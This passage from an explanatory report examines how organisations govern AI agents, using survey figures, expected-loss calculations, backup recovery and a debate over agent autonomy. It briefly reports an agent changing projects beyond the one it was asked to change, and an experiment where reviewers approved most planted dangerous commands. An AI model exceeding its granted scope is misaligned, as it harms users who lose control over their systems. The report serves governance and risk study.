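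The poll is limited because it asks about AI systems in general, and some respondents may not know about arrangements that a colleague manages. ISACA also sells credentials in AI audit and security. But these respondents work in the professions that would handle an incident, so their uncertainty is itself a problem. In Europe, ISACA found that 59 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt a system.

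Other sources also suggest that adoption is ahead of governance:

- *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) examined regulatory filings by 100 of the largest US money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed using AI, 24 disclosed a formal governance policy. The others may have policies they did not mention.
- In a survey of 3,235 directors and executives by the consultancy Deloitte, cited in *Context Engineering* (2026), about 75 per cent of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21 per cent had a mature model for governing them.
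- A Cloud Security Alliance report, according to CIO Dive, found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents, and that 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy.

These figures show that many organisations have not set up the arrangements they would need to notice or limit harm from agents, though they do not measure how often such harm occurs. Without those arrangements, the following five misjudgements are more dangerous.

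### Treating a rare event as negligible

In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Even at that low rate, an organisation's agents would take 8,000 irreversible actions a year if they took a million actions in total. If they got 1 per cent of these wrong, and a typical mistake cost £200 to deal with, the organisation would have 80 mistakes a year, costing £16,000 in total.

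Now suppose that one in 1,000 of those mistakes is a disaster costing £2 million, such as the permanent loss of a customer database.

| Type of mistake | Expected number a year | Cost of each | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 80 | £200 | About £16,000 |
| Disaster | 0.08 | £2 million | £160,000 |

The expected loss is the average over many such years. A disaster costs as much as 125 years of ordinary mistakes, so disasters add about ten times as much to the expected loss as ordinary mistakes do, even though the chance of at least one in any given year is only 7.7 per cent (1 − 0.999⁸⁰). In about 12 years out of 13, the organisation loses only the £16,000 and may conclude that its agents are cheap to run.

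The error rates and costs in this example are invented, so each organisation needs to estimate its own. It should also measure its share of irreversible actions, which will be far above 0.8 per cent for an agent that emails customers all day. As a rough guide to scale, *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a survey by EY, a consultancy, and the AIUC-1 Consortium, in which 64 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion reported losing more than $1 million to AI failures in 2025. That figure covers all kinds of AI, not only agents.

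*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the aim of governance as getting the most output while keeping the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds. That aim works for a company that can absorb a £2 million loss, but a small company might not survive one, so it also needs a limit on the worst single loss. In the example, halving the error rate would halve both rows of the table. Narrowing the agents' access so that no mistake could cost more than £20,000 would reduce the expected loss from disasters to £1,600, down from £160,000.

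### Counting a person's presence as effective control

In ISACA's survey, 36 per cent of respondents said that people approve most AI actions, but that figure doesn't measure how well the approval works. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused fewer than 14 per cent of the dangerous ones. A company that expects its reviewers to catch 90 of every 100 dangerous actions is planning for 10 to get through, but at the testers' rate more than 86 would.

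People may also overestimate how well they understand the agents they supervise. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 per cent of software practitioners said they fully understood their agents' behaviour. In interviews for the same study, where people could describe their understanding in their own words, almost half said it was partial or absent. The two groups differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

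Financial firms recognise the general risk. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 628 firms, AI vendors and regulators, 55 per cent of financial firms named the loss of human oversight as a leading systemic risk, compared with 42 per cent of regulators. Firms are more likely to underestimate it in a particular risk assessment, where somebody writes "a manager approves each payment" and marks the risk as controlled. The assessment should also state how many bad payments the manager caught in a test.

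### Treating a written rule as a restriction

APRA found that some firms encouraged staff to experiment with AI tools but had weak controls on tools used outside approved systems. In many cases they relied mainly on policies or after-the-fact checks instead of technical restrictions. A ban on pasting customer records into an unapproved agent works only if employees know about and obey it.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) similarly distinguishes evidence of compliance from control. Suppose a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment that needs a manager's approval. The company may have a written policy, a log of the agent's actions and a record of the manager's review, yet its payment system may still accept the instruction before the manager approves it. The paper provides a framework without data, but a company can easily test the idea by having an agent submit an unapproved payment in a test copy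 of the system and checking whether the system refuses it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that anything the system permits is what the user wanted. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. Giving it access to only that project would have enforced the limit.

### Carrying trust from low-stakes to high-stakes tasks

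People may relax once an agent has done well. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 per cent of respondents said they supervised an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. One interviewee stopped paying attention to permission requests because they all seemed similar. But 70.1 per cent said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. The danger is greatest when the stakes rise but the task looks the same, as when a familiar command runs on a live system instead of a test copy.

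Organisations can make the same mistake on a larger scale. APRA saw firms moving from internal productivity tools to AI that deals with customers, with many trialling or introducing it in areas such as insurance claims and loan applications. A good record in software does not transfer easily to this work. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of its customers' tool calls, and noted that code is unusually easy to test. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort.

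An agent can appear more reliable than it is when its errors are harder to detect. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 code changes and 10 in 1,000 loan decisions. Tests reveal nine of the coding mistakes, but only one wrongly rejected applicant complains. The company would record an error rate of 0.9 per cent for code and 0.1 per cent for loans, although the true rate was 1 per cent for both. A manager who relied on those records might give the agent more loan decisions.

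### Assuming that recovery will work

A company recovering from an agent's mistake has to stop the agent, restore what it damaged and keep operating in the meantime. PocketOS had backups but spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether anyone could recover them.

A small chance that recovery fails can account for most of the expected cost. Suppose a working backup would turn the £2 million disaster into a £50,000 interruption. If the backup works nine times out of ten, the expected cost is £245,000 (0.9 × £50,000 + 0.1 × £2 million), almost five times what a company would expect if it assumed the backup always worked.

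Few of the firms APRA examined had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical AI provider. APRA expects firms to have credible fallback processes wherever AI supports critical operations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend testing the response to an incident before one happens.

The shop could rehearse in one quiet morning. Someone other than the agent's usual user would revoke its credentials and check that its subagents and scheduled jobs had stopped too. The IT department would restore the previous night's backup to an empty system while other staff processed orders by hand. The shop would learn how long each step takes and whether employees still know how to do the work.

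### Who gets the savings, and who bears the losses?

Companies are under pressure to show that agents are worthwhile. APRA found that boards were keen on the benefits of AI but relied too heavily on vendors' presentations, and that many directors lacked the technical knowledge to challenge what they heard. A team can see within days that an agent has saved it time, but a serious loss may not occur for years.

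The financial return is less obvious than the time saved. Only 22 per cent of ISACA's respondents said the return on AI had met or exceeded expectations, and another 22 per cent did not know what it was. In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent of the financial firms found the value of AI difficult to measure. Some organisations may therefore have measured neither the risk they are accepting nor the benefit they get in return.

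Losses may also fall on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose a sales team's agent saves £100,000 a year and has the expected losses of about £176,000 calculated above. If those losses fall on customers or the IT department, the project looks profitable to the sales team even though it does more harm than good. A manager who runs it for three years has about a 79 per cent chance of seeing no disaster, and may be promoted for the savings.

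Firms and regulators disagree about who should be responsible for harm from AI. In the Cambridge survey, 38 per cent of regulators said the regulated financial firm should be primarily responsible, compared with 18 per cent of firms. Firms most often preferred to decide case by case. Financial regulation traditionally holds a firm responsible for its services even when a supplier built the technology, so a firm that expects to share the loss with its AI vendor may be underestimating its own liability.

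An organisation can partly correct this by charging expected losses to the budget of the team that receives the savings. The team then has a reason to pay for narrower access or a better backup. Any estimate of the losses will be rough, but leaving them out treats them as zero.

### Do organisations give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic argues that many users are too cautious, because models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Almost all of Claude Code's turns were far shorter at the time.

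Anthropic acknowledges that these two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's figure describes how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. A 50 per cent success rate also does not show that the failures are harmless. In the internal results, agents improved as people intervened less, but this does not show that the remaining interventions were unnecessary. Models have since become more capable, which strengthens the claim about ability more than the claim about safety.

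The argument that caution takes too much time is stronger, because Anthropic found that most of its customers' agent actions were low-risk. Approving a million actions would take about 2,200 hours at 8 seconds each, the average in Yan's experiment. Approving only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take 18 hours at that rate, or 667 hours at five minutes each. An organisation could therefore examine the dangerous actions far more carefully and still save most of the time, provided that its systems can identify them in advance.

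APRA also warns that firms that fail to embrace AI may fall behind. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, by contrast, want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency for now.

Both views can be right, because an organisation may supervise harmless work too closely while giving agents too much freedom elsewhere. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can hide riskier deployments. The table applies the two views to five possible agents.

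| Deployment | What a mistake would do | Which view fits |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a sandboxed test copy | Tests reveal many faults, and the IT department can reload the copy | Anthropic's: let it run and review the result |
| Agent that drafts replies for staff to send | Usually wastes a few minutes | Anthropic's, with regular audits of the drafts |
| Agent that issues small refunds | Loses money, and small losses can add up | Anthropic's, if the payment system enforces a limit per refund and per day |
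| Agent that decides loan applications | Harms people who may never learn of the error | The agencies': keep the decision with a person who has time to examine it |
| Agent that can delete live customer records | Could cause a permanent loss | The agencies': remove the permission |

The case for more autonomy holds only if the organisation knows which of these agents it is running and can stop them. An organisation that has no register of its agents and has never tested shutting them down should start with the agencies' approach, even for the refund agent.
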